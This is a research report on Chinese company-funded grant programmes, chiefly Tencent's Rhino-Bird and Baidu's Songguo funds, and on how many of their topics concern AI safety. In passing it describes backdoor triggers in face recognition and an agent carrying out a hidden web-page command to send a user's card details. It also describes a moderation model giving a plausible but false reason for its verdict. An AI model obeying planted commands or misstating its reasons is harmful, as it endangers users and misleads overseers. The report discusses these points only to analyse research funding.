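# Company Research Funds for Chinese Academics Working on AI Safety

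## What a company open research fund is and how a project gets funded

A company open research fund is a company-funded grant competition open to researchers at any eligible university. Such funds are common in Chinese computer science. Once a year the company publishes a call, a document with the rules and a list of research questions the company has written. Academics apply to work on one question, and the winners get a small grant, usually for a year. Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, has run one of these competitions since 2013. Baidu (web search), Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), Ant Group (payments), Zhipu (large language models) and NSFOCUS (network security) also have funds.

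Some of the questions on the lists concern AI safety, in the broad sense of keeping AI systems from causing harm. Chinese academics can therefore get money for safety research from these funds, as well as from state grants and contracts that a laboratory negotiates with a single company.

### Who runs a fund, and what each party gets

Most of the funds have a learned society as co-organiser, usually the China Computer Federation (CCF), the national society for computer scientists. Under the 2023 call for the CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund, CCF and Tencent form a joint project team and together invite reviewers from universities and industry (CCF, 2023). CCF signs the contract with the winner and the winner's university on Tencent's behalf. CCF's call with the chip designer Phytium sets out much the same arrangement (CCF, 2023). The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), another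 learned society, co-runs one of Ant Group's funds.

Phytium's stated aim was to combine outside institutions' research ability with the value of its own products. Tencent shares in the results of its Rhino-Bird projects by owning the papers, patents and source code jointly with the author and the author's university.

CCF's gain is less explicit, but one of its calls suggests that the funds make its committee seats more valuable. For a 2023 fund, paid for by Huawei, for operating systems and other system software, CCF (2023) accepted applications only from executive members of its own committee on the subject. The Rhino-Bird awards ceremony and final presentations also take place at CCF's annual congress, and CCF's digital library may include the papers.

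Money is only part of the attraction for academics. Tencent's visiting-scholar scheme, outlined in *腾讯犀牛鸟访问学者计划简介* (2020), offered Rhino-Bird winners the chance to work alongside its development teams and see real applications and data, which university groups can rarely get otherwise. The scholar and the team both had to agree to a visit.

The university must be willing to sign a cooperation agreement, and the applicant must be able to sign a confidentiality agreement. The confidentiality agreement could matter more in safety research than in other fields, because if a project finds a weakness in the sponsor's product, the sponsor may prefer to keep it quiet. The scope of the confidentiality duty depends on the individual contract.

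### Open funds, negotiated projects and state grants

Chinese universities class outside research money as "vertical" if it comes from state programmes and "horizontal" if it comes from a company or another outside client. An open-fund grant comes from a company, so it is horizontal, but it differs from an ordinary horizontal project in how the company and the academic find each other. The company announces its questions publicly and a panel chooses among the applicants, whereas in a negotiated project one company and one laboratory agree on the question, price and deadline between themselves, and the public may never hear of it.

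*大模型安全性能的评测与提升* ("Evaluating and Improving the Safety Performance of Large Models", 2025) is a rare public record of company funding for safety work outside the named funds. The project is listed on the staff page of Ding Ning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and ran from December 2024 to December 2025. The university classes it as a horizontal project and gives its source as a "School-Enterprise Cooperation Project" with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The entry doesn't state the sum, describe the method or explain how ByteDance chose Ding.

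The main source of state grants is the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research across the sciences. Under the current rules of its standard grant, the General Program, researchers choose their own topics and usually have four years (*国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法*, 2026). The entry-level grant for young scientists, Category C, also leaves the topic to the applicant, whereas Rhino-Bird applicants must pick one from the list. Category C grants last three years, and male applicants must be under 35 (*国家自然科学基金青年科学基金项目（C类）管理办法*, 2026). NSFC applicants must also declare whether their project is curiosity-driven or aims at an economic or national need, according to the foundation's guide for applicants, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*.

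NSFC also runs joint funds, which it finances together with companies. Each call lists topics from the company's industry, and researchers apply through NSFC's system. The companies in the second batch of 2026 were China National Petroleum, China Communications Construction and the power company Huaneng, so most of the topics concern drilling fluids, bridges and turbines.

The state also funds research on questions close to safety. *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), the yearly guide to a state research plan on "explainable and general" AI methods, starts from the problem that deep learning is fragile, hard to interpret and too dependent on data. An academic who studies why neural networks fail can therefore apply for state funding without taking on a question set by a company.

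### One cycle, from call to final defence

In the 2023 round of the Rhino-Bird Fund, an open fund, CCF and Tencent published a call with 28 topics on 15 May and closed applications on 15 June. Applicants had that month to choose a topic, write a plan and make sure their university would sign. Each person could submit one application on one topic.

The reviewers then had about six weeks to judge the importance, novelty and feasibility of the proposed work, the applicant's plan and expected results, and the track record of the applicant and the team. The panel chose the winners and set the size of each grant. Results were due on 31 July.

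Company visits and project setup took place in August. Signing the contract was part of this stage but could take longer than the schedule suggests. Winners lost the grant if they or their university delayed signing for more than three months after the results. The awards ceremony followed in October at CCF's congress.

In March 2024 the winners handed in a mid-term report and attended a progress meeting. The projects ended on 30 September 2024, when the results were due. In October each winner had to defend the work in person at the next congress, before a panel that graded it and gave out prizes. A winner who broke off the work for personal reasons had to account for the spending and return any unspent money.

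The dates change little from year to year. The 2022 round also opened on 15 May and closed on 15 June, with results on 29 July (CCF, 2022). Academics who follow the fund can plan for the next round, although they see the new topics only when the call comes out.

Some winners receive more money after the final defence. An annex to the 2022 call described a reward scheme with two parts (CCF, 2022). One was a personal prize based on the winner's rank at the defence. The other was "rolling cooperation", in which a Tencent development team and the scholar chose each other and agreed on the content and budget of a further project. The team then applied to the fund's office, which selected projects and added matching money. This later stage is much more like a negotiated horizontal project than an open competition, so the first year looks in hindsight like a trial period.

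### How large the grants are

A Rhino-Bird grant in 2023 was worth 150,000 to 200,000 yuan, or roughly 22,000 to 29,000 US dollars at 2026 exchange rates. NSFC's joint funds are a natural comparison because companies' needs shape their topics too. *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026), NSFC's call for the batch with the oil, construction and power companies, puts the average "key project" at about 2.6 million yuan in direct costs over four years. *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金民营企业创新发展联合基金（宁德时代）项目指南的通告* (2026), the call for NSFC's joint fund for private companies with the battery maker CATL, gives an average of about 2.4 million yuan, also over four years. One key project in the first call is worth as much as 13 to 17 Rhino-Bird grants. Tencent planned 20 to 30 awards in 2023, for a total of 3 to 6 million yuan, or about as much as one or two key projects.

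Key projects are large grants for senior people, though, and most academics rely on smaller ones. Li (2026) reports in *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* that NSFC supported 58,800 projects with 37.07 billion yuan in 2025. The average was about 630,000 yuan per project, but this includes both very large and very small awards. CGTN (2026) reported a 2026 budget of 41.86 billion yuan, up 2.4 billion from spending in 2025.

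The estimate for the General Program rests on a single award. Shandong University's *国家自然科学基金面上项目* (2025) records a geophysics grant from September 2025 that runs to the end of 2029 and lists the amount as "52.0". This is almost certainly 520,000 yuan, because NSFC keeps its budgets in units of 10,000 yuan. For young researchers, the closest current figure comes from a special scheme for the Ningxia region, open to people up to the age of 38. NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金区域创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026) sets the scheme's average grant at about 400,000 yuan over three years. The ordinary Category C grant may differ.

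| Grant | Sum (yuan) | Length | Per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino-Bird Fund, 2023 | 150,000–200,000 | 1 year | 150,000–200,000 |
| NSFC General Program, one geophysics award of 2025 | 520,000 | about 4 years | about 130,000 |
| NSFC young researchers' project, Ningxia, 2026 | about 400,000 | 3 years | about 133,000 |
| NSFC key project, joint fund with companies, 2026 | about 2,600,000 | 4 years | about 650,000 |

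Per year, the company grant is slightly larger than both of the modest state grants in the table, so it is a reasonable sum for an ordinary academic, although one award and one regional scheme are limited evidence about state grants in general. The main difference is that the company grant lasts only one year. That is long enough to support a student through a set of experiments, but a doctorate or a research programme that might fail at first takes several years.

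The success rates are also similar. The 2023 Rhino-Bird round selected 26 scholars from more than 230 applications across 90 universities, or about 11 per cent, according to HKU IDS, the University of Hong Kong's data science institute, which had a staff member among those selected. The General Program's success rate was about 12 per cent in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*.

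### Five classes of safety topic

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a company can use it for both a chatbot that gives dangerous advice and a stolen password. A count of "safety" topics is useful only if it separates the two meanings. Five categories are enough to sort the topics in the main funds' calls for proposals.

| Class | What the research deals with | Example |
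|---|---|---|
| Model safety | The behaviour of the AI model itself: whether it follows its makers' intentions, withstands attack and misuse, and lets people inspect and test it | The ByteDance project on evaluating and improving large-model safety |
| Reliability | Whether the model's output is correct, above all "hallucination", the confident statement of falsehoods | Measuring how often a chatbot invents court cases |
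| Content safety | Detecting or blocking unlawful or harmful text, images and video, whoever or whatever made them | Recognising a faked video of a public figure |
| Agent security | Protecting AI agents, which are models that act through software tools or deal with other agents | A way for an agent to prove on whose behalf it is acting |
| Platform security | Protecting a company's services from fraud, bots and intrusion, often with AI as the tool | Detecting attackers who tamper with the data of wind and solar generators, a 2026 topic from Huaneng |

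In doubtful cases, a topic's class depends on what the project would make safe. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions changes the model, so it is model safety. A filter that catches the same instructions on a web forum is content safety, even if the filter is a large model. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an AI assistant carries it out, the danger comes from the assistant's ability to act, so the topic belongs to agent security. Errors that arise without an attacker or a harmful request go under reliability. A topic with several tasks goes into the class that covers the most of them, and the first task listed breaks a tie.

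Another of Huaneng's topics in the 2026 joint fund shows why a rule is necessary. Its title, roughly "large-model collaborative monitoring and defence mechanisms for power systems", could mean that the models guard the grid or that they need guarding themselves. The researchers are to defend against abnormal data and adversarial attacks (inputs built to mislead a model), measure and reduce hallucination, trace chains of attacks on models across parts of the grid, and design a secure way to train models at several sites. Two of these four tasks are about attacks on models and only one is about hallucination, so the topic counts as model safety. A reader who took the first task to mean that the model watches the grid's data could argue for platform security. Any count of topics includes a few such cases, so differences of one or two between funds mean little.

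### How to find out what a fund paid for

A call for proposals lists the questions a company hoped to see answered. It doesn't show that anyone applied or that a panel found an application worth funding, so identifying the funded projects requires other records.

The best of these is an award list. CCF (2023) gives the title, leader and university of each of the ten projects supported in 2022 by a Huawei-funded database research fund, which had supported 37 projects since 2019. A reader can use such a list to sort projects into classes and look up what their leaders published afterwards. But the titles date from the start of each project, and the work may have changed since.

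University news fills some of the gaps where a fund publishes no list, but it is biased because universities announce their successes and some have busier press offices than others. Staff pages, such as the one at Xi'an Jiaotong University, are another source, but they depend on professors filling them in.

Rhino-Bird winners must include the acknowledgement "Sponsored by CCF-Tencent Open Fund" in any paper or book related to the project. A search for these acknowledgements has to allow for variants, since CCF (2020) gave the fund's full English name as the "CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Young Faculty Open Research Fund". The required wording has no project number, whereas NSFC asks winners in its joint funds to cite the grant number or give an equivalent explanation. A paper with only the Rhino-Bird wording can be linked to the fund, but linking it to one of the 28 topics takes an award list or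 guesswork.

The harder problem is that papers often thank several funders at once. Suppose five authors at three universities write a paper on attacks against language models and thank NSFC, the CCF-Tencent fund and a provincial programme. Each author may just have listed the grants they held at the time. The acknowledgement would be the same whether the state grant paid for two years of groundwork and the company grant for one student's last six months, or the reverse. It would also be the same whether the lead author took up a new subject after reading Tencent's topic list or the group had worked on these attacks for years and chose the closest topic on the list.

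Under NSFC's rules against double funding, applicants must declare any money they already have for related research, explain how the new project differs, and tell NSFC if another funder backs the same work during the review. This gives academics good reason to describe two related projects as distinct, but a single paper may still fairly belong to both.

Dates and titles give a little evidence of whether the company's question influenced a paper. It probably did if the paper closely matches a topic in the call, came out after the grant began, and is unlike the group's earlier papers. If the only evidence is a shared acknowledgement, readers can safely conclude only that the fund supported one of the authors while the work was under way.

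## The CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund

Tencent and CCF founded the Rhino-Bird Fund in 2013 for early-career academics in China and abroad. It has concentrated on AI since at least 2020, but the other fields it covers have changed. In 2020 the organisers stressed health care, energy, materials and information security. In 2022 they spread 35 topics over twelve fields, including carbon neutrality, medicine and transport. The 2023 list was the first after the release of ChatGPT, and half of its 28 topics were listed under large models. The 39 topics of 2025 fall into six areas: AI for science, large models, reinforcement learning and agents, generative AI, security and quantum computing, and databases.

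### Terms from 2020 to 2023

Under CCF's 2023 call, men could apply up to the age of 36 and women up to 41. Since their master's degree or doctorate, men could have worked at universities or research institutes for at most five years and women for at most ten. Postdoctoral researchers could not apply, and anyone who had won a grant in the previous round had to wait a year before applying again. The age limits were the same in 2020 and 2022.

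The main grant was 150,000 to 200,000 yuan in all three years, but the number of planned awards varied. The 2020 figures come from that year's call, the CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund's *2020 年 CCF-腾讯犀牛鸟基金项目申报指南* (2020), and the 2022 figures come from CCF's call.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 35 in 8 fields | 35 in 12 fields | 28 in 5 fields |
| Main grants planned | 25–35 | 30–40 | 20–30 |
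| Size of a main grant (yuan) | 150,000–200,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| Creativity grants of 50,000 yuan | 15–25 | 15–25 | none |
| Standards grants of 50,000 yuan | 3–5 | 3–5 | none |
| Planned total (million yuan) | 4.7–8.5 | 5.4–9.5 | 3–6 |

The totals are the planned number of grants multiplied by their size, and exclude prizes and follow-on money. The midpoint fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2023, partly because the call no longer included the two smaller kinds of grant. Tencent paid less than the total in 2020 because the online bank WeBank funded six topics on blockchain and big data.

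The creativity grants went to applicants who had not won a main grant. Applicants could opt in on the form, and after the panel had picked the main winners, reviewers reconsidered the rejected proposals of those who had opted in. A winner signed an agreement, developed the idea into a patent application at Tencent's expense, and received the 50,000 yuan in one payment after obtaining a patent number. The patent belonged to Tencent and the inventor's university, and Tencent could use it free of charge and with priority, according to CCF's 2022 description. The 2020 terms were the same, except that WeBank took Tencent's place for its own topics. CCF expected two to five of that year's creativity grants to go to WeBank's topics.

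This suited some kinds of safety research better than others. A university can patent something like a new detector for forged faces, but it usually can't patent a finding that an existing model fails under certain conditions. The standards grants paid scholars to join standards bodies and draft technical proposals, and Tencent's intellectual property team was in charge of the work.

In its 2022 call, Tencent also offered funded projects a pool of cloud computing. Some of the teams behind the 2023 topics offered graphics processors to student interns, or the chance to test a method on a model with about ten billion parameters. A grant of 200,000 yuan doesn't buy much computing, so for experiments on large models this access could be worth more than the grant itself.

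### Ownership and follow-on money

For WeBank's own topics, WeBank replaced Tencent as joint owner of the results with the author and the university. The calls leave the details to each contract, including whether one owner may release code without the consent of the other two. That is a minor point in most computer science, but it matters more when the software fools a payment company's face check, because that company would be one of the owners.

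Papers from WeBank's projects had to add "WeBank Special Fund" to the end of the usual Rhino-Bird acknowledgement, so a search for the standard phrase also finds blockchain papers that the bank paid for.

The "rolling cooperation" that could follow a winner's first year was selective. According to CCF's annex on the scheme, the organisers offered matching money for at most five projects in 2020. With 25 to 35 main grants planned, that was between one in seven and one in five. After a Tencent team applied for a joint project, the organisers considered the proposed research and the scholar's rank at the final defence. Scholars who failed the defence also got no personal prize.

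Winners could not apply again in the next round, so this was the only money in the calls that would fund a project for a second consecutive year. To get it, a safety project needed a product team that wanted the work to continue. A method for catching fraudsters has an obvious user at a payments company, but a study of whether a model hides its mistakes may not have one, even if the first year went well.

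### How many scholars have won

More than 2,800 young scholars from over 230 universities and research institutions have applied to the fund since 2013, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's notice *Prof. Anyi RAO receives 2025 CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund* (2025). The university credits the fund's collaborations with more than 1,100 papers and more than 390 patent applications, but doesn't give a breakdown by subject.

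The number of winners is harder to establish. In the same notice, HKUST describes Rao as selected "among over 300 distinguished scholars". A year later, HKUST's *Prof. Fangneng Zhan Receives Recognition from the 2026 CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund* (2026) describes another winner as "joining 370 outstanding scholars". A quick reading of the second notice suggests that Tencent funded 370 people in 2026.

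The fund is very unlikely to give 370 awards in a single year. In 2023 it selected 26 scholars, with a planned budget of 3 to 6 million yuan. At that year's grant size, 370 awards would cost 56 to 74 million yuan.

A running total of winners fits the two notices better, though neither settles the matter. About 11 per cent of applications succeeded in 2023. At that rate, 2,800 applicants would produce roughly 310 winners, close to the "over 300" in the 2025 notice. The rise to 370 is harder to explain, because the fund planned no more than 40 main grants in any of the three years in the table. The earlier figure would have to be a loose rounding of about 330 or more. The 300 could also be the number of applicants in 2025, which would suit the word "among" but not the word "joining" in the later notice.

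### Safety topics on the lists, 2020 to 2025

The table sorts four years of topics into the five classes. It counts ordinary software security and cryptography as platform security, because they protect Tencent's services from intruders. It leaves out topics on data privacy, digital identity for people, and credit risk.

| Year | All topics | Model safety | Reliability | Content safety | Agent security | Platform security | Share of list |
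|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| 2022 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14% |
| 2023 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 18% |
| 2025 | 39 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18% |

Five to seven topics a year were about safety in the broad sense, a steady share of the list. Most of these were about platform security until 2025, when more than half were about what AI systems write, generate and do. Model safety in the narrow sense never accounted for more than two topics a year.

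Both of the 2020 topics on model safety concerned face recognition. *Research Directions of 2020 CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Young Faculty Open Research Fund* (2020), the fund's English topic list for that year, describes Tencent's concern that attackers could defeat the fingerprint and face checks in its payment products. One topic covered ways to get past a "liveness" check, which decides whether the camera is pointed at a live person or at a photograph or mask. Researchers were to attack the system in the physical world as a black box, seeing its outputs but not its inner workings, and then make such systems more robust. Tencent offered test devices, image data and technical guidance.

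The other topic covered backdoors as well as adversarial attacks. An attacker who plants a backdoor tampers with a model during training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a certain pair of glasses, appears in its input. Tencent wanted efficient attacks and defences, and a new generation of face recognition that would be robust in practice. Both topics concern older image classifiers and the money they protect, but the research problem is similar to that of attacks on today's large models. An academic who took on either topic could fairly call the result AI safety research.

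Neither topic had a successor in 2022. The closest was one of six suggestions under natural language generation, which was to analyse generative models for interpretability, robustness, attack and defence. Two medical topics also touched on interpretability, because doctors are reluctant to use a system that can't explain its decisions, but most of the tasks in those topics were about extracting and combining medical data.

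CCF and Tencent's 2022 list had one content-safety topic, on digital watermarks and video tampering. Tencent wanted to protect creators by embedding hidden marks in images, audio and text, and to detect spliced or altered videos and locate the changes. The platform-security topics were attack detection, suspicious patterns in payment networks, compiled software and cryptographic keys. The payment topic is a borderline case. Tencent wanted both a model that finds anomalies and a way to show the evidence for each finding, so half of it was about interpretability.

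CCF and Tencent's 2023 list has a separate heading for network and information security, with four topics. None is about the safety of large models:

- Dilithium is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Tencent wanted researchers to forge signatures by measuring the power a device consumes while signing, then find defences, for use with China's digital currency.
- In binary analysis, researchers work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Tencent wanted to borrow methods from language processing for this and offered data and its own analysis platform, BinaryAI.
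- Threat intelligence means collecting data about attackers from many sources. The task was to represent such data in a common form and connect the steps of an attack automatically.
- The fourth topic was about security holes in databases, above all Tencent's TDSQL, which banks and telecoms companies use.

The exception is a topic on large models for energy. It starts from the premise that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can't guarantee safe behaviour when it controls energy equipment. Tencent named the safety and reliability of these algorithms as the main problem. One task was to put hard constraints on the trained controller's actions so that it stays stable under uncertain conditions. Another was to simulate the energy system under a given policy and check whether the policy is safe. The remaining tasks concerned efficiency and prediction, so the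 topic counts as model safety only under the tie-break rule, but it does address how to make an AI system behave safely.

Applicants working on large models could also use Topic 1.14, which invited work on large models and their applications with no limit on content or direction. Someone who wanted to study jailbreaks or alignment could have applied under it, but the proposal would have competed with every other idea about large models. All of these lists also note that applicants may go beyond the suggested directions, so the company's questions are less rigid than the rule of one topic per application suggests. The 2025 list keeps this note but has no open topic.

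Some methods associated with alignment also appear in the 2023 topics for other purposes. A topic on programming tools includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and is one of the main techniques for making chatbots follow their makers' intentions. Tencent wanted to use it to make generated code more accurate. Searching the lists for technical terms would therefore overcount safety topics.

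### What Tencent wanted solved in 2025

The seven safety topics of 2025 give the clearest picture of Tencent's needs since large models spread through its products. The descriptions in CCF and Tencent's 2025 list usually state a business problem and then suggest three to five lines of research.

#### Moderation models that reason first

Topic 5.4 is about text moderation. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer had become better at mathematics and programming, but Tencent thought nobody had yet properly applied the technique to judging whether a text is harmful. In the topic description's example, a model reviewing a news article would first skim it for the subject, then read it closely for harmful material and compare what it finds with the moderation standards, and finally weigh the findings and name the type of harm.

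Tencent hoped reasoning would improve the model's decisions and also its explanations, since users could see the reasoning. It suggested three lines of work: testing where reasoning helps, making the reasoning shorter and easier to read without losing accuracy, and letting the model skip reasoning on cases it classifies as simple. The last two are largely meant to save computing time, since every extra word of reasoning uses some and a platform moderates enormous amounts of text.

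A readable explanation may still be wrong about how the model reached its verdict, and Tencent didn't ask applicants to test for this. If a model rejects an article because of one word and then writes a sensible paragraph about the article's theme, the user would get a plausible but false reason. Shortening the explanation for readability could make this harder to notice. The description doesn't name a specific product, but the method would apply to any Tencent service that publishes text.

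#### Recognising and controlling generated content

Topic 4.5 responds to the rapid growth of AI-generated content on internet platforms. The first task is to distinguish generated text, images, audio and video from real ones. The second is risk control, which means identifying harmful material that users produce with AI and keeping the output within the rules. The third, inferring what image a user wants from the conversation and earlier pictures, has little to do with safety.

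The second task involves both content safety and model safety. Tencent's wording covers both a filter for bad images and training that stops the model from making them, but its emphasis on recognising risky content suggests it meant the filter. Tencent again named no product. The problem is harder than it was with the watermarks of 2022, because a detector has to work on content from any source, while a watermark helps only if the maker of the image put one in.

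#### Hallucination in scripts

Topic 2.3 is titled as research on hallucination in long texts, but its scope is narrower because the intended use is writing video scripts. Tencent thought that hallucination brings legal and ethical risks and could get worse as a text gets longer.

Scripts are an odd place to study false statements, because much of a script is supposed to be made up. The description suggests that Tencent had two kinds of error in mind. One is a loss of coherence over a long text, such as a character who dies in the second scene and is alive again in the fifth. The other is unreliable knowledge, such as a historical drama with the wrong emperor.

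Tencent suggested three remedies. The first is to constrain the text, during training or generation, to meet given requirements. The second is retrieval, where the model looks up documents and uses them to write. Tencent noted that existing methods can miss the context of a long script and even make false knowledge worse. The third is knowledge editing, which changes the model's parameters directly to replace a wrong or outdated fact while affecting unrelated knowledge as little as possible.

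Methods of this kind could carry over to news or legal advice, though the measure of success might differ. A producer may be satisfied with a coherent script, while a lawyer needs every citation to exist. Tencent also lists hallucination as one of five lines of work on medical models, and says it is less acceptable in medicine than in other fields.

#### Identity for agents

Topic 5.3 concerns agents that carry out tasks together. Tencent warned that if these agents can't strictly verify each other's identity, the results could include impersonation, unauthorised access, loss of property and even injury. Existing checks rely on credentials such as passwords and digital certificates, or on fingerprints and faces. Most assume a human user and a central platform, while agents may need to recognise each other automatically across many systems.

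Researchers were to develop a cryptographic identifier for each agent, a distributed system for storing, verifying and revoking identities, and a protocol by which agents prove who they are. In a simple version, an agent holds a secret key and other agents know the matching public key. Another agent checks its identity by sending it a random number to sign with the secret key, then verifying the signature with the public key. If someone steals the secret key, the system must be able to revoke the identity everywhere.

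The authentication in Tencent's topic would let agents verify whom they are dealing with, but controlling what a genuine agent may do also requires limits on its permissions. A travel-booking agent with a valid identity could read a web page containing a hidden command to send its user's card details elsewhere, and it would still pass every identity check. The description refers to agent networks in general and doesn't name a Tencent product. WeBank had paid for a topic on decentralised digital identity in 2020, so parts of the technical problem were familiar.

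#### Bots, gangs and intruders

The platform-security topics cover older problems that large models had made harder. Topic 5.5, for example, is about telling people from bots. Tencent was concerned that attackers could now use large models to imitate human behaviour closely enough to get past fixed rules, and that models that can process images could solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

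The suggested research covers the weak points of large models when they imitate or recognise behaviour over time, systems that check traffic at several levels, and ways to detect automatic operation. One suggestion treats captchas as an economic problem. Researchers would measure how different distortions of an image affect the computing an attacker needs to recognise it, then look for ways to make attacks expensive. The distortions also make the puzzle harder for people, which limits how much a website can distort the image. Tencent planned to try the results in its captcha system and to use them to protect its programming interfaces.

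Topic 5.2 is about finding criminal groups on WeChat. These groups operate through networks of accounts and change their methods to avoid detection. Tencent wanted to combine large models with graph analysis of the connections between accounts, to find whole groups and explain why they were flagged. Topic 5.1 is about long-running, hidden intrusions into computer systems. Its main tool is a graph of cause and effect that records, for example, which programs started others and which files they changed, so an analyst can trace an attack back to its origin.

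#### Agents without a safety topic

Apart from those on identity, Tencent's questions about agents mostly concern making them more capable. The 2025 list has six topics under reinforcement learning and agents. One is on agents that plan and act on their own across a browser, apps and the operating system, and another is on groups of financial agents that learn from the market and improve themselves over long periods. The browser topic mentions a secure environment for the agent to run in, and the finance topic mentions conflicts between agents, but neither includes a task on human oversight or on stopping an agent that has gone wrong.

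The exception is in topic 3.2, on training decision models for agents, where one of the four suggestions is to align the models with human preferences, with no further explanation. The suggestions aren't binding, so applicants could have built a whole project around this one. But a reviewer who compared proposals with the rest of the topic would probably also have expected better performance across tasks.

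### Projects that won grants

The fund had 28 topics and 26 winners in 2023, so at least two topics received no grant, and more than two if any topic had more than one winner. If the grants had been spread evenly, the five safety topics would have received four or five, nearly all for work on platform security. The actual distribution may have been quite different, because the number of good applications varies by topic.

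HKUST's notices describe two later winners, Anyi Rao in 2025 and Fangneng Zhan in 2026, who both work on video generation. Neither award is for a safety project, so neither is evidence that Tencent funded work on the more interesting safety questions on its lists.

HKUST's summary of Rao's project follows topic 4.8 on the 2025 list almost sentence by sentence. Both open with the commercial value of generated video for film and television, then describe the industry's demands on content and picture quality, and end with the same two aims of finding ways to judge the quality of generated video and giving the people who make it finer control. A reader can therefore identify the topic with confidence, which is rare. But the summary mostly restates Tencent's topic and includes little of Rao's own plan, so a reader can't tell what method he proposed or whether he was already working on the subject.

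The notice on Zhan's project is much more specific. He plans to generate video that viewers can watch from any angle, starting from one image or a few. During training, a video generator learns to reproduce information from a fixed geometry model about depth, camera movement and the paths of points through the scene. After training, only the generator has to run. HKUST also expects the project to produce a benchmark that measures, among other things, hallucination in parts of a scene that the input images didn't show.

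That measure is the closest either award comes to the five classes. It would measure how often a model invents things, which is a reliability question, but it is one of several checks on picture quality. The organisers announced the grant on 31 July 2026, so the project has just begun.

### The 2026 round and Tencent's doctoral grant

Tencent offered 43 topics in seven areas in 2026. HKUST names three of the areas: foundation models, autonomous and multi-agent systems, and trusted data construction. Area headings are weak evidence of safety research, even though the last two sound relevant. In 2025, the agents heading covered game-playing, finance and video streaming, and alignment was one suggestion in one topic.

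The phrase "trusted data" should be read with similar caution. It also appears in a separate programme for doctoral students that Tencent runs with the Chinese Institute of Electronics, another learned society. In the institute's 2026 list of research directions, the heading covers choosing and mixing training data, synthetic examples for agents, data for agents that operate screens, and evaluating models. Most of this work would make models more capable. If the Rhino-Bird Fund used the phrase in the same way, its 2026 area was mainly about improving training data, but also allowed some work on evaluation.

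The doctoral programme is a special round for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of large models. It includes a direction called "large-model safety alignment", which does not appear in the four Rhino-Bird lists. The entry is a single line with three tasks. The first is a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. It should handle text and images together and interpret written scoring criteria. The second task is to avoid hallucination. The third is automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness.

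Red-teaming is clearly model safety work, and research on hallucination concerns reliability. The reward model could serve safety or general quality, depending on its criteria. For example, it could penalise dangerous advice, which would help with alignment, or reward more attractive images. This research direction is one of 21 in the programme. Another, on pre-training, includes research on how language models work internally and how to interpret them.

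Rhino-Bird winners are academic staff who lead a group, while the institute's programme is for doctoral students. A student can apply to the institute's programme under a heading that names red-teaming. To propose the same idea to Rhino-Bird in 2025, the student's supervisor would have had to fit it into a topic on content moderation, generated images or the training of agents.

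## The CCF-Baidu Songguo Fund

Baidu and CCF founded the Songguo ("pinecone") Fund in 2020 for academics under 40, in China and abroad. The fund pays for one-year AI projects and is more closely tied to its sponsor's technology than the Rhino-Bird Fund is. Reviewers consider whether an applicant can work with PaddlePaddle, Baidu's open-source framework for building and training neural networks. By 2024 they also considered work with Wenxin, the family of large models that Baidu calls ERNIE in English.

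The fund appears in papers under another name, the "CCF-Baidu Open Fund". CCF (2021) used this name to announce the second round in English, and winners must write "Sponsored by CCF-Baidu Open Fund" in papers from their projects. The Chinese version of the acknowledgement uses the name Songguo, so both names refer to one fund.

### Terms in 2020 and 2024

The funding was the same in CCF and Baidu's rules for 2020 as in the rules CCF (2024) published four years later. Each planned total below is the number of awards multiplied by the grant size.

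| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants born on or after | 1 January 1980 | 1 January 1984 |
| Grant (yuan) | 100,000–200,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| Awards planned | 15–30 | 15–30 |
| Planned total (million yuan) | 1.5–6 | 1.5–6 |
| Time from deadline to results | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| Time from contract to final defence | about 10 months | about 8 months |
| Baidu technology in the review criteria | PaddlePaddle | PaddlePaddle and Wenxin |

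The age limit is the same for men and women, unlike Tencent's. Applicants need a full-time post at a university or research institute, and either a doctorate or a senior professional title.

In its 2021 notice, CCF valued Baidu's total support at "tens of millions", presumably of yuan, but only "millions" of this was project money. The rest was access to Baidu's platform, data and technical services. The rules don't guarantee any particular amount of computing time, whereas Zhipu's fund adds computing support to its grant, according to CCF (2022).

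The projects also last less than a year in practice. In the 2024 round, winners were to sign contracts in November, hand in a mid-term report in April 2025, and submit and defend their results in July. A group new to PaddlePaddle would have had to learn it during those eight months or beforehand.

Like Tencent, Baidu shares ownership of the results with the author and the university. Unlike Tencent, Baidu expects winners to release part of their work as open source. This is valuable for a safety project because other researchers can rerun a published test or attack even if a company co-owns it. But since the requirement covers only part of the results, a contract could still keep a working attack on a Baidu product private.

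### What a winner has to use and deliver

In 2020, reviewers had three main criteria, in this order: whether the applicant could do the research with PaddlePaddle and open-source some of the results, the feasibility and originality of the project, and the strength of the applicant and team. CCF and Baidu kept this order in 2024 and added Wenxin to the first criterion. In the foreword to both calls, they state that the purpose is to spread the use of China's own deep learning platform in research. Winners also have to give Baidu feedback on using PaddlePaddle.

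The deliverables were loose at first. In 2020 a winner could hand in papers, patents, a prototype, source code or tutorials, depending on the project. By 2024 the requirements depended on which of the eight headings on the topic list a project came under:

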